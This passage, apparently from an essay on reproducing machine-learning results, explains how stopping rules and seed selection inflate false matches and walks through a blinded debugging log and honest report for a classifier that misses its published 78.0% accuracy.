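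This procedure is as lopsided as selective debugging, because a success ended the attempt and only a failure led to more data. But anyone can calculate the consequences before the experiment starts and decide whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. Suppose the researchers pool both batches of data and test at the usual 5% level. If there is no effect, a single test has a 2.5% chance of a false success in the original direction, and the two-stage plan raises this to about 4.2%. If the real effect is half the original size, the first stage detects it 58% of the time and the full plan detects it at least 90% of the time.

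Simonsohn disagreed, and called the plan's sample sizes "Noisy & Wasteful". One problem is that it bases them on the original estimate, so if the original study overestimated the effect by chance, the replication will be too small.

To apply this to seeds, the researcher runs five and stops if their average is within half a point of the published 78.0%. Otherwise they run 15 more and use the average of all 20. With a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, this procedure finds a match at least 97% of the time if the published number is correct. If the true value is 76.0%, the chance of a false match is about 0.04%. That chance rises to 71% if the researcher instead tries up to 20 seeds and stops at the first one that scores within half a point of 78.0%, although the maximum amount of computing is the same.

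Nobody can do this calculation for improvised debugging, because it depends on things even the researcher doesn't know: how many changes they would have tried, how far each would have moved the score, and which ones they would have kept.

### A log that ends in a miss

The researcher who got 75.5% has already seen one score, so complete blinding is no longer possible, but a colleague can hide all the later ones. The classifier chooses between two labels and is tested on 10,000 pictures. Before continuing, the researcher registers a tolerance of 0.5 points, ten new seeds, and a three-day checklist that covers errors that could raise the score as well as errors that could lower it. Where the paper doesn't give a setting, the plan uses the software's default.

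For each change, the researcher writes down the reason before the run. The colleague runs every version with the ten seeds and fills in the average scores after the freeze:

| Change | Reason | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct the cropping | 250 test pictures had visibly lost their subject | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| 2. Remove 300 pictures from the training data | A file comparison showed that they were copies of test pictures | 76.6 | 75.9 |
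| 3. Train for 90 passes instead of 89 | The paper gives 90, and a counter was off by one | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 4. Try another resizing method (not kept) | The paper names none, so this only measures how much it matters | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| *Code frozen and scores opened* | | | |
| 5. Turn off dropout during scoring | Dropout, which disables random parts of the network, is only for training | 75.9 | 76.1 |

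Change 2 moved the score away from the target, and the researcher kept it without knowing that. The researcher found the dropout mistake while tidying the code for release, so the 76.1% isn't a blind result and needs a separate line in the report. The whole procedure took 50 training runs. The dropout repair added none, because it only required scoring the finished models again. Using three seeds for the intermediate versions would take fewer runs, but would make small effects hard to detect.

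The ten blind scores average 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. By Wang and colleagues' formula, 95% of faithful runs should score within about 0.8 points of that average. The published score is 2.1 points away, so the choice of seed is a poor explanation for the gap.

The same discoveries could easily have produced a match with the published number. Someone watching the score would have kept the cropping repair, reached 76.6%, and had no reason to compare files for copied pictures. The other resizing method and the dropout repair would have raised the average to about 77.1%, if their effects add up. With that average, five seeds give an even chance that at least one scores 77.5% or more, which is within the tolerance. Each change would have been defensible, but the leaked pictures would still be in the training data.

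The researcher publishes the log, the code and all ten scores, with a statement like this:

> We did not reproduce the reported accuracy of 78.0%. Ten runs averaged 75.9% (standard deviation 0.35, range 75.3% to 76.5%), outside the tolerance of 0.5 points that we set after one preliminary run had scored 75.5%. We chose the seeds and froze the code before seeing any of these ten scores. We then found that dropout was active during scoring, and correcting this gives 76.1%. The paper does not name a resizing method, and the alternative we tried adds 0.3 points. We completed our checklist and do not know what causes the remaining gap. It could be an error in our code, a setting that the paper omits, or a problem with the published number.
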